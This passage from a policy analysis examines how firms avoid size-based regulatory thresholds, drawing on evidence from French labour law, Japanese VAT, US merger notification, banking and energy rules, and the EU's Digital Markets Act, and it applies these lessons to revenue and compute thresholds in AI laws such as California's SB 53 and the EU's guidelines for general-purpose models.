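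Whether exemptions are justified also depends on how exempt organisations behave without an outside regulator. Defenders of exemptions for governments and universities expect public duties, internal review and the absence of a profit motive to replace much of what a regulator does. Critics expect an exempt laboratory to cut corners on safety when short of time or money, as a company might, and to keep its accidents quiet. A state laboratory could reasonably keep its exemption if exempt bodies have usually matched the safety record of regulated ones. If their records are worse, or outsiders cannot see them, it should have the same duties as regulated laboratories.

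## Do firms stay small or split up to escape a size limit?

Companies seldom admit to staying small to avoid a law, so economists look for signs of it in the sizes of thousands of companies. In most economies, the number of firms falls steadily as size rises, with fewer at 50 employees than at 40. If a costly duty starts at a particular size and some firms avoid it, there will be unusually many firms just below the limit, which economists call bunching, and unusually few just above it.

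To measure the effect, an economist fits a smooth curve to the firms that are not near the limit and uses it to predict how many firms would be near the limit without the duty. Suppose the curve predicts 40 firms with revenue between $490 million and $500 million and 185 between $500 million and $550 million, but the actual numbers are 100 and 125. There are 60 extra firms below the limit and 60 missing above it, so about 60 firms probably avoided the duty. If there were no extra firms below the limit, the economist would look for another explanation, such as larger companies buying the missing firms.

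The count doesn't show how the firms got below the limit. Some may have turned away customers, and others may have split into two companies or misreported their revenue. A legislature would want to know which, because better auditing catches misreporting but doesn't affect firms that have really stopped growing.

### A duty that costs $10 million

Suppose a safety law costs a company $10 million a year once its revenue exceeds $500 million, and the company keeps 20 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit. At exactly $500 million it makes $100 million. Above the limit, its profit in millions of dollars is:

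Profit = 0.2 × revenue − 10

Profit only gets back to $100 million when revenue reaches $550 million, so the company gains nothing by growing until it passes that figure.

| Revenue the company could reach | Profit at that revenue | Profit if it stops at $500 million | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $530 million | $96 million | $100 million | Stop |
| $550 million | $100 million | $100 million | Either |
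| $600 million | $110 million | $100 million | Grow |
| $5 billion | $990 million | $100 million | Grow |

The range in which growth doesn't pay is as wide as the cost of the duty divided by the profit on each extra dollar of revenue. A duty costing $1 million would discourage growth only up to $505 million in revenue. If the duty cost $10 million but the company kept 50 cents of each extra dollar as profit, the range would end at $520 million.

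A company with $5 billion in revenue would have to give up $890 million of profit to save $10 million, so it could escape the limit only by splitting. It would have to become at least ten separate companies, and they would have to be legally treated as unconnected. A company with $900 million in revenue would need to become only two. Splitting would save money if running two companies instead of one added less than $10 million a year in costs.

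### French firms with 49 employees

When a French firm hires its fiftieth employee, it must, among other duties, set up and fund a works council (a body of elected staff representatives), create a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and report its employment contracts to the authorities every month. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated the cost of these duties from tax records covering about 2.2 million firms a year between 1995 and 2007. Their main results are for the roughly 200,000 firms in manufacturing.

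Firm sizes usually follow a power law, so the number of firms at each size falls in a straight line when plotted against size on logarithmic scales. In the French tax records, the line breaks at 50 employees. There are more firms than expected with about 46 to 49 employees, and fewer than expected with 50 to about 58. Above that size, the line resumes with the same slope but at a lower level.

The lower line is a separate effect from the bunching. A firm with 300 employees can't sensibly shrink to 49, but it will hire fewer people if the duties make each worker more expensive. From the size of this drop, Garicano and colleagues calculated that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The result depends on how quickly the gain in output shrinks as a firm hires more people, and the other values they tried gave costs between 0.7 and 5.9 per cent.

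Firms also seemed to stay just below the limit. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees still had exactly 49 a year later, compared with 4 per cent of those with 47 and 2 per cent of those with 52. Splitting could explain only part of this, because the break in firm sizes at the limit appeared among independent firms as well as those in larger groups. But the break was weaker when Garicano and colleagues counted each group's staff together, which suggests that some groups had spread their workers over several companies.

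The estimated total cost to France is about 3.4 per cent of national income if wages can't fall freely, and 1.3 per cent if they can. In the second case, nearly all of the loss is the cost of complying, and only 0.02 per cent of national income is lost because firms are the wrong size. Firms can therefore visibly bunch below a size limit without doing much economic damage, although the estimated damage is greater when rigid wages lead to unemployment.

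Much of the bunching may also have come from firms under-reporting their staff. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated firms' staff numbers for 2002 to 2015 from the records that employers send to the social security system about each worker. In those records, the peak at 49 employees disappears.

Many firms of all sizes had given the tax office a slightly wrong figure, but the share that understated their staff rose from about 50 per cent to 70 per cent around the limit. The number of firms leaving out exactly one person jumped among those that actually had 50 employees, and the number leaving out exactly two jumped among those with 51. The pattern continued until some firms were leaving out more than 20 people. Random errors would not repeatedly produce a reported total of 49.

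Firms could do this because the tax office had little reason to check a staff figure that rarely affected the tax due. The main labour duties legally depended on a count of full-time equivalents instead, but outside unions and individual workers couldn't see the records needed to work it out, so they apparently relied on the number the firm had published. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent at 50 declared staff, but did not jump at 50 full-time equivalents.

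One case shows how hard the limit was to enforce. Workers at a French firm went to court in 2009 over profit-sharing for 2005. The works council's auditor had counted 50.31 workers in November 2004, and the employer's auditor had counted 49.98. France's highest civil court accepted the works council's figures in June 2017.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could be a major factor, because employers who lied risked heavy fines or prison and France had 2,190 inspectors. They also pointed to a rise in investment per worker near the limit, which could mean that firms were buying machines instead of hiring. However, understating the number of workers would also make investment per worker look higher. Askenazy and colleagues found no sign in the labour inspectorate's reports that inspectors checked firms' size, and the pattern of errors that led firms to report 49 workers is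 hard to explain except as deliberate misreporting.

The bunching of French firms at 49 employees is better evidence that firms avoided the duties that begin at 50 than that they stopped growing. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms declaring 49 employees later grew about as fast as firms declaring 50 or more. They don't claim that the duties cost firms nothing, since employers would then have had little reason to understate their staff.

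A developer's compute total resembles the French tax figure more than the social security records, because the developer reports it and outsiders can't easily check it. A developer just above the threshold could report a total below it by leaving out some of the compute, such as what it used to generate training data.

### Japanese groups that split up

In April 1989, Japan introduced a 3 per cent value-added tax (VAT), with a simpler method of payment for companies with sales below 500 million yen, then about $3.3 million. *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (Onji, 2006) studies whether large companies disguised themselves as several small ones to qualify.

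Under the ordinary method, a company paid tax on the difference between its sales and its purchases. The simpler method assumed that purchases were 80 per cent of sales for most industries, so the tax was 3 per cent of the remaining 20 per cent, or 0.6 per cent of sales. A company whose purchases were 65 per cent of its sales would have paid 3 per cent of 35 per cent, or 1.05 per cent of sales, under the ordinary method. If its sales were near the limit of 500 million yen, the simpler method saved it 0.45 per cent of sales, or about 2.25 million yen ($15,000) a year. A company with sales of just under a billion yen could save almost twice as much by splitting in two.

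Onji compared the sales of about 14,800 companies a year before and after the tax began, using a survey of publicly traded companies and their subsidiaries. The concentration of companies with sales of about 475 million yen, just below the 500 million yen limit, rose by 15.5 per cent. The concentration fell between about 570 million and 990 million yen, where splitting a company in two could bring each part below the limit. Changes in the mix of industries and in other company characteristics explained almost none of the shift near the limit. Onji made the same comparison for 1998 and 2000, when there was no limit at 500 million yen, and found no significant change.

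Onji also examined 7,619 subsidiaries that parent companies founded between 1985 and 1998 to find out whether companies were splitting. The tax influenced an estimated 10.7 to 12.7 per cent of the companies founded between July 1988 and March 1991. Most of the response came within a year and a half of the law taking effect.

S-Line, a Japanese trucking group, probably split its business to stay under the limit. In November 1988, while parliament was considering the tax bill, the group founded a subsidiary with the same representative, telephone number and address as one of its existing companies. The two companies' combined sales were 529 million yen, just above the limit. The group founded another subsidiary in 1990 and merged it with the existing company in 1994, after the government reduced the tax advantage. Onji estimates that the three companies saved about $93,000 between 1989 and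 1991.

Smaller groups set up new companies for savings of $10,000 to $25,000 a year, but Onji found no significant response among large parent companies. Groups often separated their transport divisions, which could run fairly independently of the rest of the business. The law had a rule against splitting, but companies could easily avoid it by choosing how to finance and own the new company.

Tax-motivated splitting cost the Japanese government about 22 billion yen ($152 million) in 1990, only 3.4 per cent of the revenue it lost by favouring small businesses. The rest went to companies that qualified without splitting for tax reasons. A similarly low percentage would be less reassuring under a safety law, because a single developer that escapes the law by splitting could own the most dangerous model.

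An AI developer would most naturally split into a company that trains models and a sister company that sells access to them, leaving the training company with little revenue of its own. California counts affiliates' revenue, so this would work there only if the two were not affiliates. Splitting a developer would also be harder than separating a fleet of trucks, because the people who train a model often work closely with those who run it for customers, and both need the same chips.

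### Deals and share prices

American merger law requires companies to notify the authorities of deals above a certain size, which gives the government time to investigate before the companies combine. According to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), smaller mergers are exempt on the assumption that they are unlikely to raise significant competition concerns.

In 2001, the main limit above which companies had to report a merger rose from $10 million to $50 million in assets of the target company, according to an American Economic Association summary of research by the economist Thomas Wollmann. Notifications fell by about 70 per cent. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to report, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between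 competitors rose sharply. He attributes practically all of the rise to companies responding to the reduced scrutiny.

When the authorities stopped receiving advance notice of deals, these companies did more of the deals that the authorities were most likely to oppose. They didn't have to shrink or split to benefit, so looking only for firms just below a limit would miss this kind of response.

Stapp (2019) objected in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that a rise in mergers between competitors doesn't by itself show that customers paid more or got worse service. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* supplies some of the missing evidence for American kidney dialysis clinics. It reports that exempt mergers almost entirely escaped enforcement, made local markets more concentrated and reduced the quality of care. Requiring notice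 of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced benefits of about $2 billion at a cost of $10 million. Dialysis is an unusually clear case because patients need a clinic near home, so even a small merger can leave a town with one provider.

The parties to a merger can also adjust its price to stay below the limit for notifying regulators. That limit now rises every year, and most American mergers escape review, according to *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post on a paper by Kepler, Naiker and Stewart. They found about 40 per cent more deals than expected just below the limit, and these deals tended to have contract terms that gave the parties more room to agree a lower official value. If the limit were $50 million, two companies negotiating a price of $51 million could settle on $49 million and make up the difference elsewhere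 in the contract, which is much easier than dismissing staff or turning away customers.

Small listed companies in the United States have also had a reason to stay below a size limit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check the assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed these requirements for companies whose shares held by outsiders were worth less than $75 million. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found that some of these companies tried to stay below the limit. Compared with similar companies, they invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, announced more bad news and reported lower earnings.

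Some of those responses, such as investing less, would have hurt the business, but others mainly affected the figure that the law used. Selling shares to insiders, for example, reduces the value of shares held by outsiders without making the company any smaller. An AI developer near a revenue limit could similarly date a large contract in January instead of December, or accept chips or shares from a customer and argue that they were not revenue. A legislature can make this harder by requiring standard accounting rules and averaging revenue over several years, though averaging would also delay the full duties for a fast-growing company.

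### American banks and the $50 billion line

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on American banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including stress tests that estimate how a bank would cope with a severe recession. New York Community Bancorp kept its average assets just below that figure for several years. Banks can do this fairly easily by selling loans to other banks or making fewer new ones.

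Banks also asked Congress to raise the limit. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, urged senators to raise it from $50 billion as his bank approached that size. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which of the stricter rules to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Lobbying to raise a limit can help many companies at once without requiring any of them to shrink. California's legislators likewise raised their revenue limit before any developer had to decide whether to stay below it.

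Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with just over $200 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, mainly blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage the risks that rising interest rates would reduce the value of its bonds and that depositors would withdraw their money. It also criticised the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for not grasping how vulnerable the bank was and not acting forcefully enough on the problems they found.

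The higher limit contributed to the bank's failure. According to the review, the Federal Reserve's looser rules after the 2018 law and its less assertive supervision had weakened oversight of the bank. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to hold more assets that it could sell quickly, and in December 2022 it would have been about 9 per cent short of the requirement. The review concluded that stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but might not have prevented the failure.

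The bank had not stayed small to avoid regulation. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. It passed $100 billion in 2021, but under the rules it was not due to take part in the Federal Reserve's stress tests until 2024. California's calendar-year revenue test could give a fast-growing AI developer a similar delay.

### Why some limits produce little response

Other size limits have much weaker effects. Italian firms with more than 15 employees had to give workers stronger protection against unfair dismissal. Schivardi and Torrini (2008) found that this made firms near the limit about two percentage points less likely to grow. They calculated that removing the effect would raise average firm size by less than 1 per cent.

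Garicano and colleagues cite this and other studies from Portugal, India and Sri Lanka. The studies find that firms grow more slowly just below a limit, but that the overall distribution of firm sizes changes little. Garicano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including patchy enforcement, errors in the employment figures and the large number of rules in some countries.

The cost of the duty seems to matter a great deal. France has another limit at ten employees, where firms have to pay social security contributions monthly instead of quarterly, help with transport costs and pay a higher training tax. Garicano and colleagues estimated that these duties added almost nothing to the cost of each worker. In Italy, the cost depended on whether a firm ever dismissed someone and lost the dispute. An owner hiring a sixteenth worker because business was good might not give this much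 thought.

How easily a firm can adjust also matters. Japanese groups responded to savings of $15,000 a year because registering another company was cheap, whereas few managers would turn down a profitable order to save that amount. Companies negotiating a merger can change the price quickly. A French manufacturer that needs 55 people to run its machines can't easily manage with 49, but it could report 49 to the tax office with little risk.

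A costly duty can therefore cause little avoidance if the measure is hard to change and someone checks it, while a duty that costs little can cause a lot if companies only have to fill in a different number to escape it. For an AI law, what is measured and who checks it may affect avoidance more than whether the limit is $400 million or $500 million.

### Have AI developers changed their plans?

It is still unknown whether any AI developer has changed its size, structure or training runs because of a threshold. The usual statistical method can't answer this because it requires fitting a smooth curve, and the five to ten American companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan expected at the frontier are too few for that.

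There are more models than companies, but outside estimates of their training compute are too rough to show whether models cluster just below a threshold. When Garicano and colleagues simulated measurement errors that were typically about half a firm's size, the bunching of firms below the size limit became almost impossible to see. Epoch AI's estimates can be off by a factor of three, so a model whose developer deliberately stopped training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP could appear in its database at 2 × 10^26.

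The laws are also new. California enacted SB 53 in late September 2025, when companies had already earned most of that year's revenue. The first full year in which a developer could have deliberately kept its revenue below $500 million was 2026, and that revenue will determine its status in 2027. New York's law has not yet taken effect. If AI developers respond as quickly as the Japanese groups did, signs of avoidance could appear in company registers and accounts during 2027.

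A drop in training compute is weak evidence on its own that a developer is trying to stay below a threshold. OpenAI apparently used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but it released GPT-5 in August 2025, when neither California's law nor President Biden's reporting rule was in force. Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was probably too low for OpenAI to stay under without giving up much of the model's performance. The timing fits better with the gains that reinforcement learning offered for little compute.

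A successful start-up would have little reason to hold its revenue below $500 million. If its revenue doubled every year, it would pass from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks. Under California's calendar-year test, it might report $400 million one year and $800 million the next, skipping the range where growth doesn't pay. Its investors would also object, because if they valued the company at ten times revenue, staying $30 million smaller would cut its value by $300 million to save $10 million a year.

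Staying below the compute threshold could be more tempting. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples would have to cut its training run by only a fifth, and would save about $17 million in chip rental at Heim and Koessler's prices. The model would be somewhat weaker, but customers might hardly notice. A developer planning a run of 10^27 FLOP would have to give up more than nine-tenths of its compute, so it is in a similar position to the company with $5 billion in revenue.

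Leading developers would gain little from cutting training compute to stay below the threshold. California's law applies to a company that has trained a frontier model, so the company would still be a frontier developer if it made its next model slightly smaller. The cut would most help a bank or retailer with billions in revenue that was training its first large model. By staying just below 10^26 FLOP, it would avoid all of the law's duties, whereas a start-up with low revenue would have only the lighter ones to avoid. Large newcomers to AI are therefore at least as likely to stay below the threshold deliberately as the small companies that the revenue test protects.

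Developers might also do more of whatever the law exempts, as merging companies did after 2001. A smaller developer in California could avoid a transparency report by using a model in-house for months to write software or train its successor, and releasing only the finished product. Commercial secrecy is already a reason to do this, so to tell whether the exemption had an effect, a regulator would need to know whether in-house use increased after the law took effect, and increased more among developers that gained from the exemption.

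A state could collect better evidence by asking every company that trains a model with more than, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP to report its planned and actual compute confidentially. A single run that ended early would not prove that a company was avoiding the limit, because developers stop training for many technical reasons. But if several companies had planned runs of about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and all stopped just below 10^26, the state would have good reason to ask for their internal emails.

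## Can a rule add up companies and training runs that belong together?

The Japanese trucking group S-Line saved tax because the law treated two companies with the same address and telephone number as separate taxpayers. A law can prevent this by adding related companies together before it applies a limit, but its drafters have to decide what makes companies related. Regulators of mergers, power plants and online services have tried tests based on ownership, distance, state control and the purpose of a product. Compute thresholds raise a further problem, because two unrelated companies can train the same model one after the other.

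### Parents and avoidance schemes in American merger law

American merger law adds companies together by finding their "ultimate parent". One company controls another if it holds at least half of the voting shares or has a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of this chain of control. The law treats it and everything below it as one "person", so a group that buys shares in a rival through five subsidiaries must add the five purchases together.

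A buyer can stay under the 50 per cent line by bringing in partners. *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes how Beazer, a British construction group, did this when it bought the American company Koppers. In autumn 1987 Beazer bought $14.8 million of Koppers shares, just below the $15 million at which it had to notify the authorities. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions in which nobody held 50 per cent. The partnership therefore had no parent, and it was too new to have the balance sheet the law used to measure a buyer's size. It bought more than $15 million of Koppers shares without notifying anyone, and Beazer later bought out the two institutions on terms the three had negotiated in advance.

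American merger law has a general rule against such schemes. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *16 CFR § 801.90* (2010), the authorities disregard any transaction or device that companies use to avoid notification, and apply the law to "the substance of the transaction". In one of the rule's examples, the owner of a chain of twenty hardware stores, each a separate company, sells them all to one buyer. The sale is split into five contracts of $12 million, one each day on successive days, so that each falls below the notification threshold. The authorities would treat the five contracts as a single sale of $60 million.

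The penalties have been small and late. Beazer paid $760,000 in 1992, almost five years after it bought its first Koppers shares. In 2016 Canon paid Toshiba $6.1 billion for a medical equipment business before notifying the American authorities, while a company created for the purpose held the voting shares. Canon and Toshiba settled in 2019 for $2.5 million each, together less than 0.1 per cent of the price. An AI developer would probably have replaced its model well before a case like this ended, so a similar rule in a safety law would need quicker enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted sooner in November 2025, when it warned the drug companies Novo Nordisk and Metsera about the structure of a pending deal.

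The rule still leaves companies considerable freedom in how they structure deals. According to HSF Kramer, they may set a price just below the limit, even expressly to avoid notification, because the buyer really does acquire less than the limit. Two companies may also form a joint company with no ultimate parent by holding 49 per cent each and giving an unrelated investor 2 per cent. HSF Kramer considers this lawful as long as the two companies have no plan to acquire the remaining 2 per cent.

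FTC staff have proposed a stricter test, under which a structure fails if its benefit comes from avoiding or delaying notification. The joint company would seem to fail, since its owners chose 49 per cent only for that benefit. HSF Kramer replies that the joint company really has no parent and will not acquire one. The two sides disagree about whether a bad motive is enough to fail a real arrangement, and a legislature that copies the rule should settle this in the text.

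A recent deal between two chip companies may fall outside the rule. In December 2025 NVIDIA paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which makes chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's founder and core engineers. FTC officials have long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset for this purpose, so the companies did not notify anyone. In March 2026 two senators asked whether NVIDIA had chosen this structure to avoid scrutiny. HSF Kramer doubts that the rule applies, because Groq still runs a business and can license its technology to others. It accepts that the rule could apply if the licence were exclusive in practice, for instance because the seller closed down after granting it.

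An AI developer could make the same kind of deal with a low-revenue laboratory by licensing its model, hiring most of the people who trained it and leaving the laboratory in business. The two companies would have no common parent, and a regulator could probably invoke an anti-avoidance rule only by showing that the laboratory's independence was a pretence. The rule would work much better against a developer that has two subsidiaries each do half of a training run, because the two halves resemble the five contracts for the hardware stores. Stopping a run at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP is more like agreeing a lower price, because the developer actually uses less compute.

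### Power plants a mile apart

American energy law gives privileges to small power plants, so developers have a reason to divide large ones. Utilities generally have to buy electricity from a qualifying plant. For a plant using a source such as wind or sunlight, the limit is 80 megawatts, counting the capacity of any other plants "at the same site". Congress left the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to define a site. A 160-megawatt wind farm could qualify only if it counted as two plants at separate sites.

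In 1980 FERC decided that two plants shared a site if they had the same owner, used the same energy source and stood within a mile of each other. This stopped developers from arbitrarily dividing one project into several, according to Covington's *FERC Revises PURPA Rules* (2020). But a developer with enough land could put slightly more than a mile between two groups of turbines.

FERC applied its one-mile rule even when two projects looked like one. The law firm Stoel Rives describes a 2012 case in which a landowner challenged a wind developer whose two facilities were more than a mile apart. North American Windpower's *FERC Confirms 'One-Mile Rule' For Wind Energy Generating Facilities* reports that the facilities shared a substation. FERC ruled that the distance was a safe harbour, meaning that a developer who met it could rely on it whatever other evidence a challenger had. FERC gave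 the same answer to protests that developers had "gamed" the law, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Staff Questions Wind Farms on Calculation of PURPA's One-Mile Rule*.

FERC changed the rule in 2020 with Order 872. Its follow-up order, FERC's *Qualifying Facility Rates and Requirements* (2020), explains how the distances now work for plants with related owners and the same energy source:

| Distance between the plants | Treatment |
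|---|---|
| One mile or less | Always one site |
| More than one mile but less than ten | Separate sites, unless a challenger shows that they are really one |
| Ten miles or more | Always separate sites |

In the middle range, utilities, state regulators and other interested parties can challenge a claim that two plants are separate by pointing to characteristics they share. The developer can file evidence in advance to show that they are separate. FERC also defined which equipment to measure the distance from, because people had argued about that too.

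The flexible middle range takes more work to administer than a fixed distance. FERC estimated that a developer certifying its own plant would spend about 9.5 hours on paperwork, instead of 1.5, if it had a related plant in that range. That is trivial for a power plant, and a comparable form would be trivial for a company with a $70 million training run. Uncertainty is the larger burden, because a developer may not be sure its second plant qualifies until a challenge has failed.

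The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the new distances in *SEIA v. FERC* (2023). It found that FERC should have assessed the environmental effects of the whole order before issuing it, but left the order in force. Developers can still avoid having plants counted together by building them ten miles apart, or by putting a solar farm next to a wind farm. FERC also left existing certifications in place, so a developer who had divided a project before the change could keep the benefit.

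A strict distance rule can also combine plants that nobody split up to avoid a limit. One Energy, a wind developer, told FERC that it had three projects within a mile of each other, each supplying a different customer directly. It feared that if one customer left, FERC would treat the three projects as a single 15-megawatt plant and deny the project that had lost its customer a concession for plants of up to 5 megawatts. An AI law that added up all of a group's training runs would have the same fault, since a company may train unrelated models, such as a language model and a weather model.

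FERC could change its test after forty years because Congress had left the definition of a site to the regulator. Federal Trade Commission staff were also able to withdraw their 2003 merger advice that special dividends, one-off payments that a company can make to its owners before a sale, could never count as an avoidance device. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend new definitions, so if developers learned to work around one, they could keep doing so until the Legislature acted.

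### Counting Chinese state companies together

Sometimes the dispute is over how many of an owner's companies to count, even though nobody has split anything. The French utility EDF and China General Nuclear Power (CGN) planned to develop nuclear power stations together at three sites in Britain. According to the European Commission's decision on the deal, Central SASAC, which holds the Chinese central government's shares in companies, owned 90 per cent of CGN, and Guangdong province owned the other 10 per cent.

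The Commission reviews a merger only if the companies' turnover is high enough, and it ruled that CGN's turnover should include that of other Chinese state companies. This put CGN above the EU's minimum, according to a news report by Price.

Wolters Kluwer's *EU merger control complications for Chinese SOE transactions* gives two reasons why the Commission added together the turnover of every energy company that Central SASAC controlled. The Commission found that CGN was not independent of Central SASAC, and that the Chinese state, acting through Central SASAC, could require or help its energy companies to coordinate. For the second finding, it pointed to an alliance of nuclear companies that a third party described as directed by the government.

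On 10 March 2016, the Commission approved the deal without conditions, as Gao (2020) notes. Because the deal raised no competition concerns whichever state companies were counted, the Commission left open which ones belonged in that part of the analysis, including whether to count those in other industries or those owned by provinces. Earlier decisions had left the whole question of Chinese state ownership open, and the law firm Gide (2016) expected the Commission to take the new approach in future cases.

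American merger rules give a different result because they do not treat a government as a parent entity, so a state-owned company can be its own ultimate parent. The same Chinese company could count as part of a huge energy group under EU rules and as a single company under American rules.

California's law could be broader than either. It treats companies under common control as affiliates whatever their industry, so if a state holding company controlled an AI laboratory and an airline, the airline's revenue would count towards the laboratory's $500 million. But the law defines an affiliate as a "person", and a government could argue that it is not a person. If that argument succeeded and a ministry owned both companies directly, they might not be affiliates, because no person would control both. Drafters who want to cover state groups should say whether a government counts as a controlling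 person and whether its tax income counts as revenue.

### Apple's three browsers

The EU's Digital Markets Act places duties on companies that run the largest online services, such as browsers, app stores and operating systems. It presumes that a service is large enough to be covered if, among other things, it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year. In 2023 Apple told the Commission that Safari was three browsers, one each for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone version was above these thresholds.

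The Commission decided in September 2023 that Safari was a single browser, because people use it for the same purpose on every device. Apple had hurt its own case by advertising the browser with the slogan "Same Safari. Different device." The Act also forbids companies from dividing a service to get below the limits.

Separate counting still helped Apple with its operating systems. The Commission treated the iPad's system as distinct from the iPhone's, and on its own the iPad's system had too few users. The Commission had to investigate further and didn't bring it under the Act until April 2024, for other reasons that included the very large number of businesses that depended on it.

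AI developers often sell several versions of a model, such as a fast one, a powerful one and one for programmers. A developer could claim that each is a separate model with its own compute total. The Safari decision suggests that a regulator should ask whether the versions do the same job and come from the same technology, and should read the developer's advertisements. The regulator could do much of this from public material, but it would need the developer's records to check a FLOP count.

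### Who controls an invented laboratory?

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. It does not define control or set an ownership percentage for it. A court would probably use the usual meaning in California company law, which is the power to direct a company's management and policies.

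Suppose a laboratory has trained a model using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and had $90 million in revenue last year. A company with $20 billion in revenue owns 40 per cent of the laboratory, a state fund owns 30 per cent and the staff own 30 per cent. The laboratory's duties depend on who can direct it, which the ownership shares alone do not show. The table assumes a board of seven directors.

| Arrangement | Who can direct the laboratory? | Revenue that counts | Status in California |
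|---|---|---|---|
| Votes follow ownership; nobody can appoint four directors | Nobody alone | $90 million | Smaller developer |
| The staff's shares carry no votes | The company, with 57 per cent of the votes | $20.09 billion | Large frontier developer |
| Votes follow ownership, but the company may appoint four directors | The company | $20.09 billion | Large frontier developer |
| Votes follow ownership, but the fund may appoint four directors | The fund | $90 million plus the revenue of the fund and every company it controls | Large if the added revenue exceeds $410 million |
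| The company's shares carry no votes | Nobody alone; the fund and the staff have half each | Probably $90 million | Probably a smaller developer |
| The company and the fund agree always to vote together | The two jointly | Disputed | Disputed |

If the staff's shares carry no votes, the company owns 40 per cent of the laboratory but has a majority of the votes, because the voting shares make up only 70 per cent of the total. If the company's shares carry no votes, the fund has exactly half of the votes. That would make the fund a parent under American merger law, but under SB 53 it could argue that half the votes let it block decisions but not make them.

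Even if votes follow ownership and nobody has special rights, the laboratory can't be sure of its status. If the staff hold their shares individually, many of them may not vote. Once the staff who do vote hold less than 10 per cent of the laboratory, the company's 40 per cent is more than half of the votes cast, and the company could choose the directors every year. A court might call that control, but it would need the voting records from several shareholder meetings.

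Contracts can have a similar effect. The large company might own all the chips the laboratory uses and be its only customer, so the laboratory would have to close if the company withdrew. Such commercial dependence does not normally count as control, though a contract that let the company decide which models to train could. If the company left those decisions to the laboratory, the laboratory would keep its lighter duties while working mainly for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

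A lower percentage would make the test easier to apply. American banking law treats anyone with 25 per cent of a bank's voting shares as controlling it. Under that test, the large company would control the laboratory in every arrangement except the one where its shares carry no votes. But investment funds often own a quarter of a start-up, so two start-ups with the same investor could count as affiliates even if they were competitors. A legislature could presume control at 25 per cent and let a start-up rebut that presumption with its shareholder agreement, much as FERC lets developers argue about the middle distances.

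The laboratory's own $90 million in revenue would already exceed the FRONTIER Act's $50 million limit. But the bill also requires $1 billion in AI spending and counts affiliates' spending, so control would still matter.

### What counts as one training run

SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Its definition of a large frontier developer mentions affiliates, but its definition of a frontier developer covers only a person that has trained or started to train a frontier model and has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute. If two subsidiaries each do half of a 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP training run, each can say that it used only 6 × 10^25 FLOP. California would have to argue that their parent "initiated the training" and used the compute through them. That is a good argument if the parent planned the whole run, but the law would be clearer if it counted affiliates' compute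 as well.

EU law handles related companies and training runs better. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its first large training run, and all later development by or on behalf of the provider counts as part of the same model. If two subsidiaries each use 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a model, and the second works on behalf of the first, the total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP passes the EU threshold. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

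As a general rule, the guidelines expect developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They give examples of what this includes:

| Compute to count | Compute that developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private training data, including data that the developer then discards | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
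| Training any existing model whose parameters the developer builds on | Training a larger "teacher" model from which the new model learns |
| | Research that helps only by teaching the staff something |
| | Training separate helper models, such as one that scores answers |

If a developer generates 100 practice answers and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100, because it could not have picked out the ten without the others.

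The Commission's exception for published synthetic data lets a developer lower its compute total by publishing the data it generated. If the total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, including 10^24 for generating unpublished synthetic data, publishing that data brings the total down to 9.2 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. The Commission's reason for the exception is that people may be unable to tell published synthetic data from other public data. That is a fair reason to exempt a company that finds the data online, but it doesn't apply to the company that generated the data, which knows where it came from.

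The guidelines also leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would count. The hypothetical imitator, which trained on answers from a leading company's model and used 8 × 10^24 FLOP itself, therefore stays below the EU threshold. The Commission could still designate the imitator's model based on its capabilities.

### When one company builds on another's model

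The guidelines have a separate test for a company that modifies someone else's model. The company counts as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original developer did. The Commission chose a proportion because the same amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the company has to notify the Commission. Some of the company's paperwork, such as the technical documentation, only has to cover the changes.

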